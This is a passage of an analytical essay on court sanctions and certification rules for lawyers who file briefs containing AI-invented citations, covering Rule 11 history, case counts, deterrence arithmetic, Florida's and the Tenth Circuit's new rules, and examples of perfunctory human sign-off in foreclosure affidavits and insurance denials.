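The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, studied these disagreements soon after sanctions became mandatory in 1983. Kassin (1985), in *An Empirical Study of Rule 11 Sanctions*, gave each of 292 federal trial judges one of ten case summaries adapted from published opinions. In each summary, a party wanted its opponent to pay its legal fees under Rule 11. The judges said whether the opponent had violated the rule, whether the violation was wilful, and whether they would award the fees. They also assessed the lawyer's motives and inquiry, and predicted how their colleagues would rule.

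Judges who read the same summary often disagreed about whether there had been a violation. Across the ten cases, 48 percent were willing to award fees. Many still looked for wilfulness or bad faith, although the 1983 amendment had replaced that test with an objective one.

Kassin also had the judges rank the three reasons for sanctions. A clear majority put deterrence first, and the rest split about evenly between punishment and compensation. Judges who put compensation first were the most likely to award fees. A judge who wants to repay a loss has less need to find fault. The study's design may have exaggerated the link between ranking and ruling, though, because legal fees are a natural measure of compensation, while a judge interested in deterrence might have preferred a reprimand. Judges were free to suggest other sanctions, but very few did.

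This disagreement weakens deterrence, because lawyers who cannot predict what a judge will do have less reason to fear sanctions. The judges could not predict each other's rulings either. They tended to underestimate how often their colleagues would award fees and to assume that others would rule as they had. Judges who had often imposed sanctions in their own courts were also harsher on the hypothetical cases, especially the civil rights ones. So some courts are stricter than others partly because of their judges, not just the cases they get.

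One group of judges read about a frivolous tax suit in two versions, one in which the plaintiff had a lawyer and one in which he represented himself. They were equally likely to impose sanctions in either version, but tended to be more lenient with the plaintiff who had no lawyer. This sensibly combines an objective test for violations with some allowance for what the signer could manage.

### Ten years of mandatory sanctions

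Kassin studied judges' behavior and left open whether lawyers changed theirs. For the Center's second study, in 1988, Willging interviewed judges and lawyers from closed sanctions cases in six districts that imposed many sanctions, judges in two districts that imposed few, and lawyers with long federal experience. He also analyzed a quarter of the published opinions that were mainly about Rule 11 from August 1983 to April 1987. More than two-thirds of the judges said that deterrence had been their main purpose in the case under discussion. More than 80 percent of the 16 judges in the high-sanctioning districts thought the rule's benefits outweighed its harms, as did half of the 14 sanctioned lawyers. Some lawyers liked having a personal stake because it helped them refuse clients who wanted to press a hopeless case.

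Most of the sanctioned lawyers had considerable experience, and many practiced in firms. They were not a marginal group of repeat offenders. Much the same is true of the lawyers in the AI cases, so the profession can't expect to solve the problem by removing a few bad practitioners.

Critics saw two main problems with mandatory sanctions. The first was side litigation about the lawyers' conduct. Willging found that this came mainly from cases with large fee awards, which gave one side a reason to seek sanctions and the other a reason to fight them. Modest fines seldom led to much further litigation and tended to help the parties settle, although both judges and lawyers warned that the threat of sanctions could also force a party to settle.

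The second was that lawyers might stop bringing novel claims or representing unpopular clients. Over a third of the lawyers worried about this, but Willging found little evidence that it was happening. But his evidence on this point is weak, because suits that lawyers were afraid to file leave no record, and he interviewed only lawyers who had kept practicing in federal court. Kassin's finding about civil rights cases gives some reason for concern, since plaintiffs in these cases often need to argue for a change in the law.

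The 1993 amendments responded to both complaints. They made sanctions discretionary, limited them to what deters, and usually directed payment to the court, so parties had less money to gain from side disputes. They also gave lawyers 21 days to avoid sanctions by withdrawing or correcting a paper, a period known as the *safe harbor*. The opponent must serve the motion on the lawyer at the start of that period and can file it only if the lawyer doesn't fix the problem in time. Before the amendments, the Supreme Court had allowed sanctions in *Cooter & Gell* even against lawyers who had already dropped their suit.

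The safe harbor gets bad papers out of a case quickly and without a hearing, but a lawyer can exploit it by leaving the checking to the other side. Rodriguez imagines a lawyer, Hal, who files a brief with invented cases. His opponent, Hillary, spends time finding out that they don't exist and tells him. Hal withdraws them within 21 days, pays nothing, and does the same in his next brief. The rule delays only Hillary's motion for sanctions, and Rodriguez acknowledges that she can expose the fakes in her own brief, so his comparison of the waiting period to a "gag" order is too strong. But if she exposes them without going through the safe harbor procedure, she can't recover her costs under the rule.

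### The honest signer who did not check

A judge who notices a false citation can, without waiting for a motion, order the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. The safe harbor does not apply to such an order. The Advisory Committee wrote in 1993 that judges would ordinarily issue one only in situations "akin to a contempt of court", and appeals courts have disagreed ever since about what that means.

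According to Rodriguez, most circuits, including the First, Third, Fifth, Sixth and Tenth, ask whether the lawyer's conduct was objectively reasonable, just as they would on an opponent's motion. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh require something "akin to contempt". The Second Circuit goes furthest and requires bad faith, a test it set in *In re Pennie & Edmonds* (2003), where a law firm had let its client submit a false sworn statement. The majority was concerned about the missing safe harbor and worried that an objective test would make lawyers hold back arguments they were entitled to make. Judge Underhill, dissenting, read the committee's phrase as a prediction of when judges would act, and pointed out that the rule-makers had abandoned the bad faith test in 1983.

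The difference can decide whether an honest but careless lawyer pays anything. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), a lawyer in New York filed a motion citing three nonexistent cases. His client had supplied them, but he thought they came from another lawyer whose skill he respected. The judge believed him, found "extreme carelessness" at most, and concluded that the Second Circuit's rule did not allow a sanction. A lawyer in Louisiana, where the objective test applies, also cited three nonexistent cases and had to pay $1,000.

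In the Second Circuit, an honest signer who did not check her citations can avoid Rule 11 sanctions in two ways. If her opponent finds fake citations, she can withdraw them within 21 days. If the judge finds them, she can show that she believed they were real. Lawyers are most at risk if they defend the fake citations or lie about them, as the lawyers in *Mata* did. The rule there still deters cover-ups, but it does much less to make lawyers check their citations.

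This protection may be shrinking. The judge in *Mata* treated "conscious avoidance" as bad faith, and a lawyer who knows that AI tools invent cases but signs without checking the citations comes close to conscious avoidance. Judges in the circuit already differ. In the Eastern District of New York in 2025, two lawyers paid $1,000 each for citing invented cases, while a third avoided a fine because the court compared her conduct to that in *Cohen*.

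The Second Circuit's worry about lawyers holding back is reasonable for arguments but hardly applies to citations. If a lawyer drops a legal theory because she isn't sure it is respectable, the court may lose a good argument. But she can look up whether a case exists, and the court loses nothing if she leaves out one that doesn't.

### Fifty federal cases

Rodriguez collected 50 federal cases, decided between June 2023 and November 2025, in which courts considered Rule 11 sanctions against lawyers for hallucinated content. Judges imposed them in 43 cases, used other powers in two, and imposed no sanctions in five. He left out cases that ended with only a general warning, so his figures do not show how often courts sanction lawyers who cite fake cases.

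Judges imposed fines in 31 of the 43 cases. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, and the median total per case was $2,000. Judges also made lawyers take courses, tell their clients, or report themselves to the state bar. Some sanctions extended to the lawyer's later cases. In *ByoPlanet International v. Johansson*, a Florida lawyer had to attach the court's order to every complaint he filed in the district for two years.

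Judges ordered payment of the other side's fees or costs in ten of the cases, and these could be much larger than the fines. The *ByoPlanet* lawyer owed $85,567.75, more than 40 times the median fine. In a Puerto Rico soccer case with at least 55 defective citations, the judge approved more than 250 hours of the opponents' legal work and awarded $24,492.10. One judge called the problem a "creation-response imbalance", because it takes a click to generate a fake brief and many hours to check which parts of it are true.

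In all 50 cases, the court itself raised the problem of fake material. The circuits' disagreement about bad faith therefore matters far more than it did when judges seldom acted on their own initiative. It is also harder for these courts to award fees, because Rule 11 allows them only on an opponent's motion. Rodriguez observes that some judges have awarded fees without express permission. The judge in *ByoPlanet* also relied on the court's inherent power and on a statute that lets courts charge lawyers for needlessly multiplying proceedings.

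Rodriguez concludes that the present sanctions do not deter and proposes four changes:

1. The Advisory Committee should spell out the minimum for AI output. Lawyers must confirm that each authority exists and supports the point, and must review the arguments for logic, clarity and merit.
2. The objective test should apply whether a judge or an opponent raises the problem.
3. The safe harbor should not cover nonexistent authorities. Withdrawing them would no longer prevent a sanction, but could reduce it.
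4. Judges should be able to award the other side's expenses when they act on their own initiative.

The second proposal is the strongest. The standard for judging a false certification should not depend on who discovers that it was false, because that does not change what was certified. Judges could still consider honesty when deciding how severe a sanction to impose.

The third has a drafting problem. Rodriguez's text removes the safe harbor for papers containing "non-existent legal authorities", but he writes in his explanatory note that this also covers invented quotations and other false representations of law. A real case with an invented quotation is not a nonexistent authority, so the text would miss many of the errors that courts now see. The note's broader version would cover them, but lawyers constantly accuse each other of misrepresenting cases, and they could then seek sanctions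 over ordinary disagreements without waiting 21 days. A better version would cover only nonexistent cases and invented quotations, which a judge can confirm by looking up the citation.

The fourth would pay opponents to look for false citations, so more of them should be found. It also risks bringing back the side litigation of the 1980s, which was driven by large fee awards. The risk is small for invented cases, since there is little to argue about once a search finds nothing. But the proposed text would allow such awards for any violation of Rule 11, including making a claim without enough evidence, and disputes over whether the evidence was sufficient could easily revive the side litigation.

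### What the count of cases can show

Rodriguez's main evidence that sanctions do not deter is that the number of cases kept growing. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains the best-known count, a public database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026.

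Most of the people in these cases are not lawyers, though headlines often present the cases as lawyers misusing AI. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, downloaded the database on October 12, 2026, and counted 1,492 entries from the United States. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves, 587 involved lawyers, and a few involved experts, judges or others. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 in 2026 by the day of the download.

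That increase does not by itself show that sanctions fail, because lawyers were using AI much more. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Judges and opponents had also learned to look for fakes, and courts had become more likely to write about them.

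Suppose, as an invented example, that lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year, 1 percent contain a fake citation, and courts detect a tenth of those, producing 10 decisions. In a later year, lawyers file 60,000 such briefs, 0.5 percent contain a fake citation, and courts detect 30 percent of those, producing 90 decisions. The number of decisions has risen ninefold even though the share of briefs with a fake citation has halved.

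New cases have recently begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. The database is still being updated, so the recent figures may rise. It would be just as hasty to credit sanctions with the decline, which Charlotin himself attributes largely to better AI models and tools.

Some evidence goes against a simple version of his explanation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. Invented citations did not decline steadily, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent of its citations, a significant step backwards. Newer models also cited more cases per document. But GPT-5.1 is now well behind the best models, and lawyers increasingly use tools that search a legal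 database, so the experiment provides little evidence about the second half of 2026.

Comparing lawyers with everyone else gives a rough test of whether fear of sanctions is the main cause of the decline. Courts can sanction both groups, but only lawyers can lose a license or a professional reputation, so fear of sanctions should reduce the lawyers' share of cases, whereas better AI tools would help both groups. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) put lawyers at about 40 percent of the US cases at the start of June, and their share was 39 percent in Vaquill AI's October figures. The nearly unchanged share fits Charlotin's explanation better, though a few months of cumulative totals aren't enough to confirm it.

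The count may also miss the shift Elrod noted toward false quotations, which are harder to spot. If lawyers now file fewer invented cases and more invented quotations, the count could fall faster than the number of false statements.

Testing whether sanctions work would require checking random samples of briefs, including unchallenged ones, and comparing strict and lenient courts before and after they changed their approach. The existing counts can't substitute for this because they leave out every fake that nobody caught and every accurate brief.

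### When does checking pay?

Without such a study, it helps to work out what sanctions would have to do to change a lawyer's mind. The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose a brief has 60 citations and each takes three minutes to check. At $200 an hour, checking them all costs $600 of the lawyer's time. Suppose also that the fine for filing a false citation is $2,500. A lawyer who cares only about money will check if the expected fine is larger than the cost:

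chance of a fine × $2,500 > $600

The chance of a fine must therefore exceed 24 percent. This condition is hard to meet, because the lawyer pays only if the unchecked brief contains a false citation, somebody notices it, and the judge imposes a fine.

If the AI tool gets 1 citation in 100 wrong and its errors are independent, about 45 percent of such briefs will contain at least one false citation. Vaquill AI counted 587 entries for US lawyers, and only 158 of them, or 27 percent, recorded a sum of money above one dollar. On these assumptions, even if courts noticed every bad brief, the chance of having to pay would be about 12 percent, half of what is needed for a $2,500 fine to persuade the lawyer to check.

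Besides any fine, a lawyer facing sanctions must spend unpaid hours answering the court, and may lose clients, face discipline, or have to pay the other side's fees. The next table adds some of these losses, again with invented amounts.

| What the lawyer stands to lose | Total | Chance of being caught above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|
| The fine | $2,500 | 24 percent |
| Plus $7,500 of unpaid time answering the court | $10,000 | 6 percent |
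| Plus $20,000 in lost clients and fees | $30,000 | 2 percent |
| Plus $60,000 for the other side's fees | $90,000 | 0.7 percent |

For a lawyer who stands to lose $30,000, checking is financially worthwhile if courts catch about 1 in 22 of the briefs that contain a false citation. This suggests that publicity and professional discipline do more than the fine to deter lawyers who carefully weigh the risk. But a lawyer with a valuable reputation has much more to lose from them than one whose clients never read about sanctions.

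The client may suffer most when a judge strikes a brief or dismisses a case, and usually could not have checked the citations. According to Rodriguez, the passenger in *Mata* had a respectable argument that he had sued in time, on a question the Second Circuit had not settled, but his lawyers relied on fake cases and never made that argument properly. Losing a case can still deter the lawyer, who may go unpaid or face a malpractice claim.

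Better AI tools make deterrence harder. If a tool gets only 1 citation in 1,000 wrong, about 6 percent of unchecked 60-citation briefs will contain a false one. The $2,500 fine is then too small to make checking worthwhile, even if courts catch and fine every offender, and a lawyer with $30,000 at stake will check only if courts catch about a third of the bad briefs. Lawyers will notice that skipping the check rarely causes them trouble. Fewer errors may mean less total harm, but readers will have less reason to expect the ones that remain.

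All this assumes that lawyers weigh the odds, but many sanctioned lawyers seem not to have done so. Some did not know that the tool could invent cases, and others assumed that a colleague had checked. A larger fine has little effect on a lawyer who does not think she is taking a risk. Sanctions can still help by making her aware of the risk, which is how the 1983 rule had most of its effect, according to Willging. That benefit shrinks as the warning becomes familiar, and by 2026 few lawyers can have missed it.

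Besides imposing larger penalties, courts could raise the chance of detection by running each new brief through software that looks up the cited cases. Doubling that chance deters as much as doubling every cost in the table, including the reputational ones that a judge does not control. Lawyers can use similar software before they file, and Hicks describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. If these tools cut the cost of checking from $600 to $60, the $2,500 fine would be enough whenever the chance of paying it exceeded 2.4 percent. But the saving applies mainly to confirming that cases exist. Someone still has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the brief, and that remains expensive enough to tempt people to skip it.

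## Should a signer have to certify more, or disclose the use of AI?

Courts sanction a lawyer only after a false citation has reached them, so judges and rule-makers have also tried to change what filers state beforehand. A disclosure rule makes filers say whether they used AI. A review certificate makes them say that a human checked the AI's text. A reminder only tells them that their existing duties still apply. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court tried having filers make a statement about the work itself, that its authorities exist and its citations are accurate. Many rules combine two of these approaches, and each approach lets a reader infer something different.

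### "Approved by a human"

Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Dallas, was among the first to act. By July 2023 lawyers in his court had to certify either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases.

Later that year the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a similar certificate in its Rule 32.3. Filers would certify that they had used no generative AI in drafting, or that all the text it generated, including citations and legal analysis, "has been reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". A reader could infer that somebody had looked at the AI's text, but not who, or what they had compared it with. Starr's version was better on what the text was to be compared with.

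The Fifth Circuit published 16 sets of comments on its proposed rule, and even supporters disliked the words "a human". Lance Stevens, a Mississippi lawyer, approved of the proposal but feared that review by just anyone would become the accepted standard of care. Alan Goldstein, a California lawyer, wanted the reviewer to be an attorney admitted to the court or someone under that attorney's direct supervision. Lawyers at the firm Carlton Fields, which had banned generative AI from its legal work, suggested the wording "the lead lawyer signing the document" instead.

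Gary Sasso, the firm's president, thought the proposal was "almost worse than no policy at all". A junior could confirm that each cited case existed and that the brief reported it accurately, he wrote, but nobody would have looked for the authorities that the brief left out. This objection still holds, because a certificate about "generated text" covers only what the system produced. Sasso's premise that generative AI cannot think and works like a phone's autocorrect is much less convincing now.

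The certificate also did not cover false citations from other sources. The immigration lawyer in *Dec v. Mullin*, who thought she had copied two nonexistent cases from an old brief, could have sincerely certified that she had used no AI. Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer in Maryland, told the court that invented citations were much older than ChatGPT. She quoted a 1972 Supreme Court case that described a prisoner who made up authorities such as *Aesop v. Fables* and wrote eloquent opinions for them. Other prisoners then began citing his inventions.

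Elefant preferred a certificate stating that a human had verified all the research, whatever tool the lawyer had used. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in San Antonio, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, proposed a shorter one stating that all citations and legal analysis had been reviewed for accuracy. Their version would have covered the copied brief in *Dec*, but it left out the words "by a human", so a lawyer could arguably have signed it after having a second AI system review the first one's draft. A review by AI may be good enough for confirming that cases exist, which software does well, but it is a doubtful way to check legal analysis.

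Other commenters thought the court needed no new rule. Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, compared AI-focused court rules to pet rocks and fidget spinners. Joshua Cottle, of San Antonio, argued that Rule 11 was already sufficient, and attached a version of his argument he had drafted with ChatGPT. The court dropped the proposal in 2024.

Cottle's argument was flawed because Rule 11 governs trial courts and the Fifth Circuit hears appeals. The court still fined Heather Hersh in *Fletcher* two years later, so the objectors were right that it could punish such a lawyer without a new rule. They were less convincing in suggesting that the existing rules already made clear what a signature on an appeal brief certifies.

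Unlike the Fifth Circuit, the Tenth Circuit has gone ahead with a certification rule. From January 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian report that draws on Reuters, says they must verify that each authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the argument. This is a big improvement on "reviewed for accuracy", because a lawyer who has only edited a draft for style or searched for the case names can see that she has not done these checks.

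The sanctions are more questionable. The court may treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document or dismiss the appeal. РАПСИ reports that the court may sanction the lawyer, the client or both. Rule 11, by contrast, protects a represented client from fines for the lawyer's bad legal arguments.

When the court proposed the rule in September, its clerk, Chris Wolpert, said that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted papers nobody had checked (InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) relays his remarks from Reuters). A certificate can help if it makes a lawyer stop and think before filing, but it will help less if she routinely pastes it into every brief along with the word count.

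### Does the reader need to know about the AI?

Some judges want filers to disclose AI use even when they have checked everything. The Northern District of Texas requires disclosure on the first page of a brief. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, one judge's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* combines disclosure with a review certificate. Every filing must state whether its drafters used generative AI, and everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign the statement. If they used AI, each must certify that "the filer or another human" personally reviewed the language for accuracy and that all citations refer to real authorities.

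The Colorado order's requirement that every drafter sign is unusual and useful. It would have made Steven Schwartz, who wrote the *Mata* brief but did not sign it, sign a statement about the AI and the citations. It would have helped less in *Wadsworth*, where two of the three lawyers contributed nothing to the draft.

The best argument for disclosure is that judges and opponents have limited time and need to know what to check more closely. *Farris* supports this argument. Steven Howe's file name accidentally disclosed his use of AI, and the judges grew suspicious and found his false quotations.

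Opponents reply that the signature already covers everything in the brief, whoever or whatever drafted it. They argue that readers who trust the signature don't need a label disclosing AI use, and that anyone else should check the brief anyway. They are right that the signer's duty is the same with or without AI. But readers know that some signers neglect that duty, so it is reasonable to want a clue about which briefs are most likely to contain errors.

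The label becomes less useful for finding bad briefs as more people use AI. If 50 of 1,000 briefs are AI-assisted and one in five of those contains an invented case, a judge who checks only the labeled briefs reads 50 and finds 10 bad ones. If 900 of the 1,000 are AI-assisted and one in a hundred of those contains an invented case, the judge has to read 900 to find 9 bad ones, and might as well check them all. The first situation is roughly what judges feared in 2023, and the second is closer to where the profession is going.

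The label also depends on the filer knowing whether AI was used and saying so honestly. Elefant said she could not find out whether an ordinary search feature she had used in a legal database relied on AI. She had also asked two chatbots to polish a few sentences of her comments, and did not know whether that would count. Michael Cohen, the client who supplied the false cases in *United States v. Cohen*, had thought Google's chatbot Bard was a "super charged search engine". His lawyer did not know where the cases came from and would have certified that nobody had used AI, which would have falsely reassured readers. Hersh admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly.

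Objections based on legal rights have done badly so far. A plaintiff in Colorado argued that a standing order on AI certification compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, denied due process and equal protection, and encroached on work product (a lawyer's confidential preparation for a case). The court found no merit in any of these arguments, The Volokh Conspiracy reported in April 2026. Elefant had conceded that a lawyer's choice of research tool is probably not work product, but she worried more that courts would go on to demand prompts and search strategies.

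Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* opposes labels on practical grounds. It argues that lawyers will avoid AI for fear of stigma or of accidentally breaking a vague rule, and that clients will then pay more for the same work. It also objects to an order that would require lawyers to identify, by page and line, which words came from AI and which from human editing. This objection is fair, because after a few rounds of revision the question may have no answer, and a false sentence does equal harm whether a person or AI wrote it.

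The fear of stigma rests on one lawyer's experience and a prediction, and the hope that labels make lawyers more careful is no better supported. It would help to know whether judges respond to a label by checking the brief or by trusting it less. If a label only leads the judge to look up the citations, a lawyer with a sound brief loses nothing by disclosing. If the judge gives the argument less weight, disclosure hurts the client, and other lawyers learn not to disclose. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same brief with and without a label. They could also see whether false citations became rarer in the Northern District of Texas, relative to neighboring districts, after its civil disclosure rule took effect in September 2025.

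Disclosure makes more sense where readers know little about how people usually produce the work, which is one reason some software projects and police departments use their own labels. Judges now know, without a label, that a brief may contain AI-drafted text.

### Reminders

The Eastern District of Texas took a lighter approach. Its Local Rule CV-11(g) originally required only people without lawyers to verify that any computer-generated content in their filings was accurate enough to comply with Rule 11, evidently because the court assumed that lawyers did not need the reminder. In October 2025 the court announced that the rule would cover "all litigants" from December 1, because it was seeing more filings with unchecked AI output, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* (2025).

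Litigants there have to check AI output, but they do not have to state that they have done so, so the reader of a brief learns nothing new from the signature. However, the signer can no longer say that she did not know the output needed checking. This is most valuable for people representing themselves, who account for most of the American cases in Charlotin's database and may never have heard of Rule 11.

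Even a reminder can misstate the duty. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, a federal judge in Texas, reminds filers that under Rule 11 the person signing a paper "remains fully responsible for its content" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Judges AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist*). Taken literally, this means the signer warrants that the whole document is accurate, but Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry.

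Some courts see no need for even a reminder. Leonie Brinkema, a federal judge in Alexandria, Virginia, said in June 2026 that her division planned no AI standing orders but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, according to Baker Botts (2026). Connecticut's state judges, by contrast, now require filers to verify AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence independently or risk losing the case, as Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reported. A committee advising Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has proposed that filers certify that they have thoroughly reviewed any AI-generated content, including summaries of legal principles. The public had until November 24 to comment, according to Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026).

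The same brief may therefore need a disclosure of AI use in one court, a certification of human review in another, and neither in a third.

### What Florida's signers now promise

That kind of patchwork led Florida's Supreme Court to act. Several of the state's judicial circuits had issued their own orders on disclosing AI use and certifying accuracy. On May 28, 2026, the court replaced them all with one amendment to Rule 2.515 and barred lower courts from imposing such requirements by any means (*In re Amendments*, 2026). Lower courts may still teach people about AI and warn them about sanctions.

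Under the amended rule, each signer represents four things on filing:

- (A) he or she has read what is being filed;
- (B) there are good grounds for the filing, "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief";
- (C) the signer is not filing it for delay;
- (D) "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

The first three items closely follow the federal rule of 1938. Florida's signers still certify that they have read the document, which federal signers have not had to do since 1993. The list does not mention a reasonable inquiry. The last item is new and does not mention AI.

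Only (B) includes the words about knowledge and belief. (A) and (C) don't need them, because a signer can hardly be mistaken about whether she has read a document or why she is filing it. (D) lacks them too, even though she can be honestly wrong about whether a case exists. On its ordinary meaning, then, (D) is a warranty of accuracy, and a single nonexistent case breaches it.

The sanctions provision fits this reading because it applies to "any filing inconsistent with this representation" and does not require that the signer be at fault. But a court "may" impose sanctions, after notice and a chance to be heard, so a judge can find that the representation was false and still decline to sanction a lawyer who took care. The justices did not explain why they left the qualifier out, and a Florida court might still read one in.

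Even careful people will sometimes breach a warranty. Suppose an AI tool gets 1 citation in 100 wrong and a careful lawyer catches 19 of every 20 errors. About 2 percent of her 40-citation briefs will still contain a false citation, so if she files 50 a year, she will breach Florida's rule about once a year. Without checking, she would breach it 16 or 17 times. She may also repeat an error from a source she had good reason to trust, such as a judge's AI-assisted opinion that garbled a quotation.

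It seems reasonable to make a signer warrant that the cases she cites exist, even if she could breach that warranty despite being careful. She can confirm that a case exists in seconds, and if she doesn't, the judge, the law clerk and the opposing lawyers each have to check. A warranty also spares the court an argument about how she checked. Under Florida's clause, the judges in *Fletcher* could have established the breach by looking up the quotations, without questioning Hersh about her methods. If a careful signer breaches the warranty, it would be fair to make her correct the brief and pay for the other side's wasted time, but not to reprimand her.

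The words "accurately cited" could mean only that the case name, volume and page are right, or also that the quotations are genuine, or also that the case supports the sentence it follows. A lawyer can check the first two in minutes by opening the source, but the third is often a matter of opinion. Both sides in a lawsuit may cite the same decision for opposite conclusions, and if each warrants that it supports her, one is in breach whenever the judge picks a winner. Risinger made the same objection to warranties of disputed facts. Florida's courts would do better to limit the clause to citation details, quotations and perhaps plain facts such as whether an earlier court affirmed or reversed. Whether a real case supports an argument can stay under (B), where honest belief is enough, although that leaves Florida with a weak rule for the errors that are hardest to spot.

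### Barksdale's version

The day after the Florida decision, Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, emailed the committee that drafts the federal rules. In *Rules Suggestion*, Barksdale (2026) proposed adding a fifth item to the federal list: "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited." She hoped this would prevent more standing orders from judges who saw a gap in Rule 11. The wording is almost identical to Florida's, but Rule 11(b) limits every item to what the signer believes after a reasonable inquiry, so the signer would be certifying an inquiry rather than giving a warranty.

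The difference shows when a careful signer misses an error, or when a careless signer's brief happens to be correct. In each case in the table, AI drafted the brief and nobody else checked it.

| What the signer did | Fifth Circuit's proposed certificate | Florida's clause | Barksdale's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked carefully, and every citation is right | True | True | True |
| Checked carefully, but missed a false citation | True | False | True |
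| Checked nothing, but every citation is right | False | True | False |
| Checked nothing, and one citation is false | False | False | False |

Under Florida's clause, the signer therefore makes a promise about the citations but doesn't assure the reader that anyone looked them up. If a lawyer reads an AI draft once and trusts it, and the citations happen to be right, she has told the court nothing false about her authorities. More lawyers will be in that position as tools improve. Under Barksdale's clause, her certification would be false, though courts that follow *Keegan* might not sanction her, and usually nobody would find out.

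The two versions almost coincide for invented cases but differ more for subtle misquotations, which a careful person can overlook.

Barksdale's clause would also add to the present Rule 11, under which the signer certifies that her "legal contentions" have support. Under the approach of *Golden Eagle*, a lawyer who cites an invented case for a correct statement of law can argue that her contention was sound. She could not make that argument under a clause that covers the authorities themselves. But the clause would leave the 21-day safe harbor and the Second Circuit's bad faith test in place. Changing those would require further amendments like the ones proposed in *Harboring No Hallucinations*.

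Barksdale suggested that the committee look at the comments on Florida's rule, which were due by August 11. It is unclear whether the comments led to any change, or how the committee treated her suggestion in its October 2026 agenda. Hers was number 21 of more than 50 suggestions that the U.S. Courts had listed for the civil rules by November. The prospects for AI rules in general look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the federal judiciary's work on them, partly because of the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. That difficulty is an obstacle to a disclosure rule, as Elefant found with her search engine, but it need not delay Barksdale's clause, which applies equally to a chatbot's invention and to *Aesop v. Fables*.

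## When does human review catch errors?

A court can require filers to certify that a human reviewed an AI draft, but the certificate does not show whether the reviewer could have noticed errors. Mortgage lenders and a health insurer in the United States have had people sign documents so fast that they could hardly have noticed any. Neither case involved generative AI, and outside lawyers drafted many of the lenders' documents, so review can become a formality even when people write the drafts.

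### Seventy-two seconds per affidavit

In roughly half of US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. One of its employees usually swears in an affidavit that the lender holds the mortgage and that the borrower has fallen behind on payments. Judges often decide the case on such papers without a trial.

Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), taken for a case over a Maine woman's mortgage, he testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and might have signed 10,000 the previous December. About 400 arrived each day. If he had spent eight hours a day only on these, he would have had 72 seconds for each, but he also ran a team of 14.

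Stephan compared the borrower's name and the main sums with the company's computer system "in general terms". He did not read every paragraph or look at the exhibits, although he swore in the Maine affidavit that a true copy of the loan note was attached. He relied on the outside lawyers who had drafted the affidavits to get the rest right. At another bank, Chase, Beth Ann Cottrell testified that she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*.

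The US housing department (HUD) inspector general's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), part of an investigation of five large lenders, found that some of the bank's signers had signed up to 600 documents a day, or one every 48 seconds over eight hours. Most checked only that their own name was typed correctly. The bank had made them "vice president of loan documentation" so that they could sign, and one had previously worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller. In a 2008 email, signers were told to have the day's affidavits, often more than 100, ready by noon and were advised to set aside 30 minutes for the job, which allows 18 seconds each for 100 affidavits.

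The signers told senior management that they could not cope, and management shortened the deadlines. One manager and her staff then began reading and verifying every affidavit before signing it, to find out how many people the work needed. Within days the backlog was so large that her superiors noticed and ordered her to go back to signing without reading. Her experiment suggests that Wells Fargo had not hired enough people to do the checks the affidavits described, so better training or a sterner oath would have changed little.

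Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* reported that the inspector general reached broadly the same conclusions about all five lenders. In February 2012 the federal government and 49 state attorneys general announced a proposed $25 billion settlement with them.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had bone pain, and a blood test confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. A doctor employed by his insurer, Cigna, signed a letter refusing to pay the $350 for the test because it was not "medically necessary".

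In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna produced such letters. A system called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis") compared each claim with a list of the tests that Cigna accepted for each illness. Company doctors then signed off on denying the mismatched claims in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. Each took an average of 1.2 seconds, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 claims took 10 seconds. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in those two months.

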